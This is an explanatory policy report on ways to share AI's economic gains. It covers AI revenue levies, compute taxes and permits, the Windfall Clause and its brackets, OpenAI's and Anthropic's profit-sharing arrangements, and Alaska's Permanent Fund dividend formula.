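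The remaining objection is that the United States or China could block the tax, as American tariff threats have done to several digital services taxes. One proposal is for a group of countries to act together, as the European Union did when it enforced its data protection law despite American opposition. A joint tax would be harder to block than Canada's digital services tax was, but it would still expose every member's exports to retaliation.

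They want the law passed early even if the tax starts late. They worry that a state that relies on AI revenue would need its citizens less, as some oil states do, and so have less reason to share the money.

### A levy on AI revenue in a simulated economy

Wossnig tested a 10 percent levy on AI revenue in the simulation of an AI-importing country described earlier, which follows 2,000 households over 600 periods. In the model, robots replace people in routine work, and AI replaces people in office and professional work. The foreign owner of the AI keeps a quarter of the value produced in office and professional work as pure profit. The levy still raised 3.7 percent of output when the servers moved abroad, because it applies to sales inside the country.

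Wossnig also used the simulation to test whether the tax base disappears once a government taxes it. He raised the levy from zero to 40 percent and let the AI owner respond by supplying less capability. Revenue was 5 to 25 percent lower than without the response, but it kept rising with the rate. Output fell to about 78 percent of its untaxed level, a large loss, although its size depends on how strongly the owner is assumed to respond. The model also caps the loss in each period, so it cannot rule out a rate at which revenue would start to fall.

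Companies can reduce tax revenue more by shifting income on paper than by moving servers. In the simulation, when the owner can book part of the licence fee in a low-tax country, revenue from a full set of taxes falls from about 7.6 to 5.3 percent of output, and foreigners end up owning 48 percent of the country's capital instead of 34 percent. Tax officials would therefore have to base the levy on what residents pay for AI, not on where the company reports earning the money.

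Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a levy of about 3 percent on model revenue. Wossnig prefers taxing revenue to taxing tokens, because revenue rises with the value that the AI owner extracts. The simulation contains no tokens, so the case against token taxes rests on reasoning rather than a test. The simulation also cannot show whether 3 percent is the right rate. If the levy's proceeds were proportional to its rate, 3 percent would raise about 1.1 percent of output in the simulated economy.

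Today the levy would raise far less than in the simulated economy, where AI has already taken over most office work. Even if the government could tax OpenAI's and Anthropic's sales worldwide, 3% of their combined annual revenue would come to $3.2 billion, or less than $10 for each US resident.

Competition could keep the levy's revenue small. In another experiment, rival developers and free open models gradually remove the AI owner's markup. Foreign ownership of the country's capital falls toward zero, but so does the profit that the levy was meant to share. Residents would benefit from cheaper AI but receive little or no payment. If AI companies instead gained pricing power and took over more of the economy, their profit could rise from an eighth of output to almost half.

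### The objection to taxing tools of production

Korinek and Lockwood object to most of these levies while people remain the main consumers, a period they call Stage 1. They rely on a standard result from Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees (1971) that governments should generally not raise revenue by taxing what businesses use in production. Suppose a company can process its invoices with staff for $100 or with AI for $90. A 20 percent tax raises the cost of AI to $108, so the company uses staff. The economy spends $10 more on the same work, and the government collects nothing from the tax.

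A tax on owning chips has a similar effect, because it discourages companies from building data centers that would otherwise be profitable. Taxing tokens that people buy for their own use does not interfere with production, so Korinek and Lockwood would exempt only business purchases from a token tax.

Exempting sales to businesses leaves a narrow tax base. If a developer earns $1 billion and 80 percent comes from businesses, a 10 percent token tax collects only $20 million. A broad consumption tax would also collect money when customers buy the cars, insurance or legal advice that those businesses produce with AI, so a separate token tax would add little.

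The exemption also undercuts one of Irwin and colleagues' reasons for taxing AI. They observe that governments tax labor more heavily than capital, which gives companies a reason to replace people with AI even when people would do the work as cheaply before tax. But a company that replaces its staff with AI is a business user, so it would pay no token tax under their proposal. Lowering taxes on wages would reduce this incentive without making AI more expensive.

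Korinek and Lockwood allow some exceptions in Stage 1. A government that cannot raise its consumption tax far enough could add a tax on compute. Taxing technology that replaces workers might also encourage companies to develop tools that make workers more productive instead. That works only while labor is still valuable, and the tax would raise less revenue as companies shifted to those tools.

They relax the objection in Stage 2, when autonomous AI systems use much of the output themselves and a consumption tax misses it. A tax on compute then becomes one of the few ways for people to receive part of that output. The tax would still slow the growth of the machine economy, but in this stage the government has to choose between growth and consumption. They recommend taxing the AI systems and exempting AI development.

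### Why a token tax may fade while a hardware tax lasts

Growiec and colleagues reach a different conclusion about compute because they ask which input will be scarce. At first, they expect a token tax that funds a UBI to reduce inequality more than a capital tax would, since ownership of AI software is especially concentrated. But they add that AI companies could disguise their prices more easily than machine owners could.

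They expect the token tax to become irrelevant in the long run, because software's share of income shrinks once software is plentiful, whether or not people are still essential.

The table shows the revenue from a 10 percent tax on each kind of income under full automation, assuming the tax doesn't change behavior. It uses the same invented numbers for the model as before, with output starting at 100.

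| AI input | Output | Tax on software income | Tax on hardware income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 140 | 3.2 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 220 | 2.4 | 19.3 |
| 1,000 | 246 | 0.4 | 24.3 |

Revenue from software rises fivefold and then almost disappears. A payment tied to software revenue would do well in the early years, while legislators were designing the scheme, but fail after people had come to depend on it. Revenue from hardware keeps rising and ends at nearly 10 percent of output.

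A real token tax might not fade so completely. The price of tokens covers both the model and time on the chips that run it. If software became nearly free, most of what customers paid would go to the owners of the chips, and a percentage tax would still collect a share. But it would miss robots, factories and companies that run AI on their own hardware. The tax would also last longer if developers kept the kind of markup that Wossnig assumes, which the model of Growiec and colleagues leaves out. Wossnig and Growiec's team disagree largely about how competitive the market for AI models will be.

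Korinek and Lockwood worry that a hardware tax would be especially harmful if chips and robots are what limits growth, because it would discourage companies from building them. Growiec and colleagues warn that capital moves between countries much more easily than labor, so many such taxes would need international agreement. An installed data center is hard to move, but a company can build its next one in another country.

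### Permits to build compute

A government could instead charge companies before they build. Growiec and colleagues discuss a plan by Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under the plan, countries would agree to limit the total production of robots and compute and to confine AI-run industry to special zones. Governments would auction tradable permits and distribute the revenue to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend".

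Growiec and colleagues treat this as equivalent to a tax on compute and robots that funds a UBI. The owners keep their capital, and only part of the proceeds goes to everyone else. They think the scheme would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax, because companies must pay before building and officials could watch the zones closely.

The revenue depends on how many permits the government sells. Suppose a server costs $300,000 to build and will earn $500,000 over its life, after running costs and in today's money. Companies would bid up to $200,000 for a permit, so a government that sold 100,000 permits would raise $20 billion, or about $59 for each US resident. If it sold 200,000, the additional servers might lower the price of computing enough that each server earned only $380,000. Bids would then fall to $80,000, and the government would raise $16 billion. If it offered more permits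 than companies wanted, the permit price would fall to zero.

Compute permits earn money only while the limit on compute keeps it scarce. In the European Union's carbon market, for example, the permit price fell from nearly €30 a ton in 2008 to under €5 in early 2013, after recession left companies with more permits than they needed. Citizens who relied on a compute dividend could come to favor a tight limit that made AI more expensive for everyone.

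If a permit lasts as long as the server, the government receives all the money when the company builds the server and nothing while the server generates income. Annual permits would spread the revenue over the server's life, so payments would come closer in time to the income from compute. The limit also needs international agreement, because a country acting alone would mostly push construction abroad.

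### A share of the compute itself

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested in a 2024 podcast interview that people might one day receive "universal basic compute" instead of a basic income. Everyone would get a share of an advanced AI model's capacity, which they could use, resell or donate to research.

The value of a right to compute or tokens would depend on how the law defined it. Suppose each citizen receives 10 million tokens a month when a million tokens cost $10, so the allowance is worth $100. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the same allowance would sell for $7.69 after one year and 59 cents after two. Citizens could still do as much with the tokens as before, but selling them would no longer bring in enough to help much with expenses such as rent.

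A right to a percentage of total compute capacity would hold its value better. In the invented economy described earlier, compute earns 2 of the 100 units of output in the base year, so a right to a tenth of capacity would be worth 0.2 percent of output, or about $180 a year per person at the US level. After AI doubles real output, the same right would be worth 2 percent of output if a few AI companies keep the gains, and 5 percent if hardware is scarce. It would also be worth more if AI systems bought most of the capacity for themselves, a case where a consumption tax would fail.

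Reserving a tenth of compute capacity for citizens has almost the same effect on the owners as a 10 percent tax on their income from compute, and it discourages building new capacity in the same way. It also adds a market that many recipients would find difficult to use. Someone who needs cash would have to sell the allowance, probably through a broker to one of a few large companies, and those companies could hold down the price. Chips are of little use without a good model, so the model's developer would also influence the allowance's value. A government agency could spare recipients this trouble by renting out the whole share and paying them in cash, which would make the scheme an ordinary dividend.

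Many people short of money would sell their future rights outright if they could, a risk Growiec and colleagues warn about for basic capital. The right would also have to cover a share of the capacity in use each year rather than a particular set of chips, because chips lose value. Wossnig assumes that AI compute loses 18 percent of its value annually, which would cut the value of a fixed set of chips by more than half in four years.

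## What would AI companies owe under a windfall commitment?

Taxing profits or compute requires a law and often the tolerance of other governments, but a company can simply promise to give away part of its profit. The promise costs least if the company makes it while enormous profits are still unlikely. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, sets out the most developed version of this idea. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first proposed the clause, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Windfall Clause*.

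A company that signed would owe nothing until its yearly profit hit a level few companies have ever reached. Above that level, it would owe a share that rose with its profit. The promise would be a binding contract with a distributor, an organization that receives the money and spends it for the benefit of humanity.

### How the brackets work

The formula compares a company's profit before tax with gross world product (GWP), the total annual output of all countries. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted any such formula to meet six criteria:

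- **Transparency:** outsiders can easily check what a company owes.
- **Scale-sensitivity:** the amount depends on the size of the world economy.
- **Adequacy:** the payments are large enough to ease the problems that motivate the clause, such as unemployment and inequality.
- **Pre-windfall commitment:** companies pay small amounts before their profits become enormous, which tests the system and shows that they meant to be bound.
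- **Incentive alignment:** a company always keeps more money by earning more.
- **Competitiveness:** signing doesn't cripple a company against rivals that haven't signed.

They then sketched an illustrative set of brackets. Each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket, as with income tax. The middle column shows the brackets in dollars for a GWP of $125 trillion, roughly the present level.

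| Yearly profit as a share of GWP | In dollars today | Share owed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $125 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $125 billion to $1.25 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.25 trillion to $12.5 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12.5 trillion | 50% |

Suppose a company makes a profit equal to 2 percent of GWP. It owes nothing on the first 0.1 percent, 1 percent of the next 0.9 percent, and 20 percent of the last 1 percent. In total it owes 0.209 percent of GWP, or about 10 percent of its profit. Today this would be $261 billion out of a profit of $2.5 trillion, enough to give everyone alive about $32.

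Because the brackets move with GWP, a company whose profit grew only as fast as the world economy would owe a constant share of world output. A company below the threshold would reach it only if its profit became a larger share of that output, whereas ordinary large companies would eventually exceed a fixed dollar threshold.

### What companies would owe today

In 2018, only the oil company Saudi Aramco had profits above 0.1 percent of GWP, according to O'Keefe and colleagues. Apple, the most profitable technology company, earned about 0.06 percent. Several technology companies have since passed that threshold. Alphabet, Apple and Microsoft each earned more than $125 billion before tax in their latest full financial years, as did Aramco, and NVIDIA earns more than that in two quarters.

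NVIDIA's latest quarterly operating profit was $77.5 billion. At that rate it would earn $310 billion a year, or about 0.25 percent of gross world product. Under the illustrative brackets, it would owe 1 percent of the $185 billion above the threshold. That is $1.85 billion, or about 23 cents for each person in the world. Its profit would have to quadruple to reach the 20 percent bracket.

The AI developers are much further from the first threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion. Even if all of that counted as profit, a full year at that rate would be about a sixteenth of the threshold. OpenAI is losing money and would owe nothing.

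Like the corporate tax, the clause therefore collects nothing from a company that spends its revenue on computing power. It could also miss the companies that receive that money. O'Keefe and colleagues aim it at firms that build or use AI systems capable of earning a windfall, and a chipmaker does not clearly fit that description.

### Ten companies or one

The amount owed depends heavily on how many companies share the profit. The table splits a total profit of 9 percent of GWP equally among different numbers of companies, all of which have signed the commitment.

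| Companies | Profit of each, % of GWP | Total owed, % of GWP | Per person worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.609 | $245 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.227 | $187 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 0.845 | $129 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.08 | $12 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0 | $0 |

A single company with profits of 9 percent of GWP would owe twenty times as much as ten companies with profits of 0.9 percent each. Each of the ten would earn almost four times as much as NVIDIA does now, but none would reach the 20 percent bracket.

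O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause for the case in which very few companies end up with the wealth from AI. Its brackets suit that case but work poorly for a general rise in capital income. If labor's share of income collapsed because thousands of businesses replaced their staff with AI, those businesses could keep all of the gain and owe nothing. Applying the brackets to the combined profit of all signatories, then dividing the bill in proportion to profit, would make the total owed the same whether one company or ten earned that profit. But what each company owed would then depend on its rivals' profits, which would make signing less attractive.

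Under these brackets, a company could also owe less by splitting up. A company that earned 1.8 percent of GWP would owe about $211 billion. If it split into two equal companies and gave its shareholders stock in both, they would owe $20 billion in total. To prevent this, a contract would have to keep covering the original business as a whole after the split.

### Would the promise hold up in court?

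Directors of a US corporation must act in its best interests, so a shareholder might sue to stop them from giving away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues examine the law of Delaware, where a large share of big American companies are incorporated. Courts there usually defer to directors' reasonable business decisions, including donations, because goodwill can benefit the company.

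Delaware courts also require gifts to be reasonable in size, and use the federal limit on charitable tax deductions, 10 percent of a company's taxable income, as a guide. The clause would exceed 10 percent of profit once a company earned more than about 1.9 percent of GWP. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the company signs. They compare it to the stock options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which later produced a gain of over $5.3 billion. That would have been absurd pay for a company valued at about $100 million earlier that year, but nobody knew when Facebook granted the options that they would be worth so much.

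*The Windfall Clause* estimates the expected cost for a hypothetical company with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, in 2010 dollars. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year, given a projected gross world product of $268 trillion. Discounting future payments at 10 percent a year gives an expected cost today of $649 million, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor of 2015 gave that year.

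That figure is probably too low. Their formula multiplies each payment by 0.9 for every year of delay, whereas discounting at 10 percent normally means dividing by 1.1. The usual method gives about $1.08 billion. A large company could still afford that, but the estimate depends on the windfall being remote. If the same company had a 10 percent chance of owing the same payments starting in 15 years, the expected cost would be about $129 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that companies will become less willing to sign as their prospects improve. The legal defense would also weaken as the expected cost rose.

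Once a company had signed, the clause would become harder to overturn over time. Shareholders would generally have three years to challenge it, and a Delaware court has held that continuing to perform a contract doesn't restart that period. American courts also tend to enforce promises to charities. Even if a judge decided that the directors had been wrong to sign, O'Keefe and colleagues think the court would be very unlikely to take the money from an innocent distributor.

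Delaware law may be more favorable to windfall commitments now than in 2020, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both become public benefit corporations, which must pursue a social good as well as profit.

### Ways around the promise

A company could try to avoid paying by moving profit to a subsidiary, as companies do to avoid tax. To prevent this, the clause could cover the whole group's profits worldwide, including profits that national law and treaties prevent a tax authority from taxing.

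Selling the AI business to a company that hasn't signed a windfall clause would do little to help shareholders. For example, the business might be worth $3 trillion, and the clause might eventually take $1 trillion. If the company sold the business for $3 trillion, the proceeds would count as profit and the clause would apply to them. The company also could not legally pay out all its money as dividends first, because Delaware law allows dividends only from what remains after liabilities, and the clause would be a liability.

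Accounting is a weaker part of the proposal. O'Keefe and colleagues define profit as income before income tax and leave the detailed rules for later, partly so that companies can reinvest without a penalty. The more spending the rules let a company subtract, the longer it can grow without owing anything. O'Keefe and colleagues find a formula based on stock market value promising, because a company can't push its own share price down without angering investors. But under that formula, a company could owe money in a year when it made no profit.

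The hardest problem is that a company that owed serious money under the clause would be among the richest organizations in the world, able to hire the best lawyers, exploit loopholes or corrupt officials to avoid paying. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts in a country with strong institutions, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor a stake in the company and access to any AI that would help the company in court. They admit that a contract cannot guarantee that the rule of law survives.

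### Why would a company sign?

O'Keefe and colleagues expect signatories to gain goodwill, recruit staff more easily and face less risk of punitive taxes or nationalization. They describe a precedent from the Belgian Congo, where a mining company, Union Minière, made huge profits from uranium while the United States was building the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalization, it offered the colonial government a check worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor refused it, preferring not to draw attention to the company's profits.

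A pledge might also make the race to build powerful AI less dangerous. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a Windfall Clause to a mathematical model in which companies feel pressure to release AI before it is safe. In the model, companies benefit from joining in a wide range of scenarios, and they join more often when the competition is more dangerous. They rarely want to withdraw, even after learning how capable their rivals are.

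In a hypothetical race, two companies compete for a prize of 100. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning, for an expected value of 50. If one rushes, it creates a 25 percent risk of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, but its chance of winning if no disaster occurs rises to 75 percent. Rushing has an expected value of about 56 (0.75 × 0.75 × 100), so each company rushes.

Now suppose the winner must give away 40, and each company values money spent on the common good at half as much as its own. Winning is worth 60 + 20 = 80, and losing is worth 20. If both are careful, each still expects 50. Rushing is worth 0.75 × (0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 20), or about 49, so caution is now slightly better. This result depends on the companies caring about what the donations achieve. If they valued donated money at nothing, rushing would be worth 0.75 × 0.75 × 60, or about 34, while caution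 would be worth 30.

Whether a pledge slows a race also depends on its size. The companies in the example give away 40 percent of the prize. Under the illustrative clause, a company would give away that share of its total profit only if the profit equaled around a third of world output. A pledge designed to slow a race would have to be far more generous than that clause.

No AI company is publicly known to have signed a Windfall Clause. The models assume that companies are bound by one, but real companies answer to investors who may prefer a rival without the obligation. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest paying the distributor in non-voting shares and letting the company sell new shares with a prior claim on profits. That would reassure new investors but weaken the clause. If a startup later sold 90 percent of itself on such terms, the distributor would have a claim on only a small part of the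 company.

### The effect on investment, and the case for tax instead

The clause takes a share of all profit above the threshold, including the normal return that investors require. Suppose a company in the 20 percent bracket considers a data center that would earn 12 percent a year before tax, and its investors require 8 percent. After US corporate tax at 21 percent, they would get 9.5 percent, so the company would build. If the clause took another 20 percent of the pre-tax profit, they would get 7.1 percent, and the company wouldn't build. A cash-flow tax avoids this by exempting the normal return. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that some investment could be lost, but consider sharing the gains more important once one company's profit passes the threshold.

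They also agree that taxation has advantages, since elected governments are more legitimate and better at enforcing payment. Signatories would still pay ordinary taxes, and they suggest letting a broad, well-designed global tax replace the clause. They favor the clause because it needs only a few companies' consent and the money can cross borders. In Wossnig's simulation of a country that imports its AI, corporate tax raised almost nothing. A global clause could send money to such a country without changing its tax treaties, but only if the distributor chose to.

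The clause has an indicator and a formula for what companies owe, but no rule for distributing the money, which is the largest gap in its design. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch several possible distributors, including a fund that would finance the most effective health and development projects. They doubt that all the money should go to universal cash payments. Malaria prevention, for example, may do more good per dollar. A company could therefore keep its promise in full without any citizen receiving a payment.

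### OpenAI's profit cap and what replaced it

OpenAI came closest to a binding windfall commitment. It began as a nonprofit and in 2019 created a company that could raise money from investors but capped their returns. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times their investment. Anything above the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

OpenAI abandoned its profit caps in October 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. Regulators in California and Delaware approved the change, which kept the nonprofit's oversight, according to *Compute Is the New Currency*, a note by the law firm Goodmans. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26 percent, then worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant, which gives it the right to additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

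The two arrangements pay off in different circumstances. The table uses an illustrative total of $1 trillion for all investors' caps and leaves out the warrant.

| Total paid to all owners over time | Nonprofit's part with the cap | Nonprofit's part with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
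| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

With the cap, the nonprofit would have received nothing from a moderately successful company and almost everything from an overwhelmingly successful one. The stake gives it a steady share in either case. That is more useful if AI profits are merely large, but it gives up most of the money if they are extreme, which is the scenario the Windfall Clause was written for. The warrant restores some of that money, though the public terms don't include the number of shares.

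The change also shows that a voluntary commitment may not last long. The cap was a legal obligation, but the company replaced it, with regulators' consent, six years after creating it and before the cap had led to any payout. Investors had a strong interest in the change, while the people who might have benefited from the excess profit had no contract or vote.

Selling new shares to investors reduces the foundation's percentage stake in OpenAI. If it still held 26 percent at the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in November 2026, its stake would be worth $325 billion. It can get cash from that stake only by selling shares or receiving dividends, and a loss-making company has little to distribute. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that the foundation committed $1 billion to grants in 2026.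 That is about $3 per US resident, and it goes to projects the foundation selects.

### Anthropic's willingness to pay

In its *Economic Policy Framework*, Anthropic (2026) says it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share" and that AI companies with transformative returns would have an obligation to make sure people share in them broadly. The framework gives no amount, rate or date. It lists consumption taxes, levies on tokens or compute, and higher capital gains taxes among the possible sources of revenue, but does not advocate any of them.

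Anthropic made a more specific commitment in October 2026, shortly before its stock market listing. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5 percent of Anthropic's shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a fund inside the company. The board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent increase in the company's value above a set baseline. O'Keefe and colleagues had suggested a similar variant, in which a company owes shares instead of cash, and more of them as its market value rises.

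The announcement can be read in two ways, and Argentina's creditors went to court over a smaller ambiguity. If each step means growth of 50 percent on the previous step, a company worth ten times its baseline would have passed five steps, and the fund could hold 15 percent of it. If each step means half of the original baseline, the company would have passed 18 steps, and the fund could hold 41 percent. With a baseline of $1 trillion, those stakes would be worth $1.5 trillion or $4.1 trillion.

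The larger difference from a Windfall Clause is that the increase is optional, and the board decides whether to make it. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a trust whose trustees appoint their successors elects four of the seven directors, and the company's founders control the vote for the other three through a special share. Nobody outside the company has a contractual right to the additional 2 percent.

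The fund also has wide discretion over spending because it is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so it doesn't have to distribute at least 5 percent of its assets a year as private foundations do. Pollard and Grantham-Philips quote Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, who sees the pledge as "more of an intention to do things in the future". The same structure allows payments to individuals that a charity couldn't make. Anthropic mentions direct distributions to specific populations as a possibility, but it had not decided who would qualify.

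Individual owners have made separate pledges. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, according to Fortune (2026). Elon Musk has pledged SpaceX shares to American children, according to IBTimes UK (2026). These gifts could be very large, but their size depends on the donors' choices as well as on AI's output.

### The Windfall Trust

One of the distributors that O'Keefe and colleagues sketched was a trust whose equal beneficiaries would be all living people, who could sue trustees for misusing the money. An organization called the Windfall Trust has since taken up the idea. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, describes the organization's aim as a fund that would entitle everyone born on Earth to a share.

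In Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust*, Anna Yelizarova proposes paying a basic income to the poorest people first and raising the floor as the fund grows. The order matters when the sums are small. A company earning 2 percent of GWP would owe $261 billion, which comes to $32 a year for each person alive, but about $326 a year, or nearly a dollar a day, if it goes only to the poorest 800 million.

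The trust works on the legal, governance and distribution questions that such payments would raise. It has no windfall to distribute, because no company has come close to earning one and none is known to have promised it a share. The Future of Life Institute also suggests the fund could be seeded with a small part of the wealth AI creates, so that it could start before any company reached the threshold.

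## What has Alaska's oil dividend shown?

Unlike the Windfall Trust, Alaska has had money to pay people. In 1976, a year before oil began to flow through the pipeline from the Arctic coast, voters amended the state constitution to save part of the revenue in an investment fund, the Alaska Permanent Fund. The fund has paid nearly every resident an equal yearly dividend since 1982. For more than three decades, a formula in state law set the amount. The formula is still law, but legislators now choose the amount themselves.

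### From the oil field to the fund

A company that pumps oil from state land owes Alaska a royalty, which is a share of the oil's value. The state constitution requires Alaska to put at least 25 percent of its royalties into the Alaska Permanent Fund, and Alaska Statutes' *Sec. 37.13.010. Alaska permanent fund* (2018) raises this to 50 percent for leases issued after December 1, 1979. If a barrel is worth $80 and the royalty is one-eighth, the state collects $10. It saves $2.50 of that under an older lease and $5 under a newer one, and most of the rest goes into the state budget.

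The royalties enter the fund's principal, which the state may invest but not spend. The state-owned Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation manages the investments. Interest, dividends, rents and profits from selling assets go into a second account, the earnings reserve. The legislature can spend from that account by a simple majority vote, according to the corporation's *Alaska's Largest Renewable Financial Resource*.

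Royalties now add little to the fund. By June 2023, the fund had received $19.2 billion in total royalty deposits and was worth $78 billion, according to yearly figures from the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation. In the nine months to March 2026, it received $331 million in royalties and $5.6 billion in realized investment income, according to the corporation's *Board of Trustees Ethics, Audit & Cybersecurity Committee Meeting* (2026).

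### Why the fund no longer depends on oil

The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation managed $91.6 billion in April 2026, including $31.0 billion in publicly traded shares, whose performance it measures against a world stock index (*Monthly Performance Report*, 2026). Most of the fund's income therefore comes from companies and property outside Alaska. The state's oil output fell from about 2 million barrels a day in 1988 to less than half a million in the 2020s, while the fund kept growing. In 2015, the year after the oil price began to collapse, the formula produced a dividend of $2,072, its highest until then.

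The same separation would help a country that wants a share of AI's gains but has no AI companies to tax. Alaska has no large AI developer, yet the fund's public shares returned 29.5 percent in the year to April 2026, probably in part because AI stocks rose. The fund would keep its shares wherever the companies moved, whereas Ireland's corporate tax windfall could shrink if a few foreign companies left.

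Spreading the money so widely also weakens the link to AI. If AI companies made up 10 percent of a fund and tripled in value while its other holdings stayed flat, the fund would grow by only 20 percent. A US proposal that cites Alaska as a precedent would create a fund that holds AI shares directly.

### The dividend formula

The formula has two parts. Alaska Statutes' *Sec. 37.13.140. Income* (2018) sets the income available for distribution at 21 percent of the fund's net income over the last five fiscal years. Half of that amount is for dividends:

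dividend per person = 0.5 × 0.21 × net income of the last five years ÷ number of recipients

Net income here means realized income, which excludes gains on assets the fund hasn't sold. Using five years of income smooths out good and bad years. The distribution also can't exceed the latest year's income plus the balance of the earnings reserve.

The table shows the calculation for the 2026 dividend. It covers July 2021 to June 2026 because fiscal years end in June. The number of recipients comes from the Legislative Finance Division's *Transaction Change Detail* (2026), which puts the cost of a $1,000 dividend at $674.1 million.

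| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Realized income, fiscal 2022 to 2026 | $4.5bn + $2.5bn + $4.2bn + $5.9bn + $8.2bn = $25.3bn |
| 21 percent of that | $5.32bn |
| Half, for dividends | $2.66bn |
| Divided among 674,000 people | about $3,900 |
| Amount the state paid | $1,200 |

The corporation's own calculation for 2023 follows the same steps and arrives at $2.25 billion, or about $3,300 each. That year residents received $1,312.

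The next table compares recent payments with the formula, assuming 674,000 recipients each year. The first two rows come from Juneau Empire's *This year’s official Permanent Fund dividend*. The 2024 and 2025 figures match the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Department of Revenue Announces 2024 Permanent Fund Dividend Amount and Energy Relief* (2024) and *Department of Revenue Announces 2025 Permanent Fund Dividend Amount* (2025), and the 2026 figure matches the Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). In three of the years, legislators added energy relief to the dividend.

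| Year | Paid | Energy relief included | Formula | Paid as a share of formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $3,284 | about $650 | $3,900 | 84% |
| 2023 | $1,312 | none | $3,300 | 39% |
| 2024 | $1,702 | $298 | $3,500 | 49% |
| 2025 | $1,000 | none | $3,900 | 26% |
| 2026 | $1,200 | $200 | $3,900 | 30% |

The formula amount varied by less than a fifth over these years, but the actual payment fell by about 70 percent between 2022 and 2025. The legislature, rather than financial markets, caused almost all of the instability.

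The formula itself counts investment gains only when the fund sells the assets, a flaw that would matter for an AI fund. If a fund bought shares in an AI company for $1 billion and they rose to $5 billion, the gain wouldn't raise the dividend while the fund kept them. If the managers sold, the whole $4 billion would count at once. The Alaska fund had $17.2 billion of unrealized gains in December 2025.

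### The percent-of-market-value rule

A percent-of-market-value rule avoids this problem by paying out a fixed percentage of the fund's value. The corporation's trustees had supported such a rule since 2003, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *SB 26 and Percent of Market Value Methodology*, and the legislature adopted one in May 2018. The Alaska Legislature's *Conference CS for Senate Bill No. 26* (2018) set the yearly withdrawal at 5.25 percent of the fund's average value over the first five of the preceding six fiscal years. The rate fell to 5 percent in July 2021.

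Under the rule, the withdrawal for fiscal 2027 is $4.0 billion, which is 5 percent of the fund's average value at the end of fiscal 2021 through 2025 ($79.9 billion). The average leaves out the year that has just ended, so legislators know the amount a year in advance. Withdrawals rose from $2.7 billion in fiscal 2019 to $3.8 billion in fiscal 2026, and fell only once, by less than 1 percent. The fund's realized income ranged from $2.5 billion to $8.2 billion over the same years.

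Averaging also delays the effect of a crash. If a fund worth $80 billion fell to $48 billion and stayed there, the next withdrawal would still be $4.0 billion. It would then fall by $320 million a year for five years, to $2.4 billion. The delay works against recipients in a boom. If the fund grew by 15 percent a year, the withdrawal would grow at the same rate but equal only about 3.4 percent of the fund's current value.

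Withdrawing 5 percent a year would be roughly sustainable under the corporation's 2023 projections, which assumed a return of 4.7 percent a year after inflation. If the fund grew only with inflation of 2.5 percent, 5 percent of the lagged average would be about 4.6 percent of its current value, just under the assumed return. Actual returns have been lower. Over the five years to April 2026, the fund earned 6.7 percent a year before inflation, against its objective of 9.5 percent. In May 2026, trustees discussed a senator's proposal to cut the withdrawal rate to 4.5 percent, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *September 2 2026 APFC Board of Trustees Regular Meeting Packet* (2026). The cut would reduce the fiscal 2027 withdrawal by about $400 million, or nearly $600 per recipient.

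The withdrawal also can't exceed the balance of the earnings reserve, even if the whole fund is worth far more. The trustees want a constitutional amendment that would merge the reserve with the principal. State law requires a yearly transfer from the reserve to protect the principal against inflation, but legislators skipped it in seven of twelve years, leaving an estimated shortfall of $4.6 billion. They did move an extra $8 billion into the principal in fiscal 2020 and 2022.

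### Two laws that don't fit together

Up to fiscal 2018, the fund had paid out $24.4 billion in dividends and almost nothing for public services. Since then, the yearly withdrawal has gone to the state's general fund, which pays for both dividends and services, and it now provides about two-thirds of general fund revenue. Keithley's column *The Permanent Fund Corporation’s most recent numbers show it continues to underperform* cites a state forecast that the withdrawal will average $4.37 billion a year through fiscal 2035, compared with $1.76 billion from oil.

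The 2018 law limited the total withdrawal but did not change the dividend formula (Bailey, 2018, *Legislature passes Permanent Fund bill*). For fiscal 2027, the formula would take $2.66 billion of the $4.0 billion withdrawal, leaving $1.3 billion for everything else. The withdrawal comes to about $5,900 per recipient, and each recipient got $1,200 in cash. Some of the rest reached residents as schools, health care and other services, and through the lack of a state income or sales tax.

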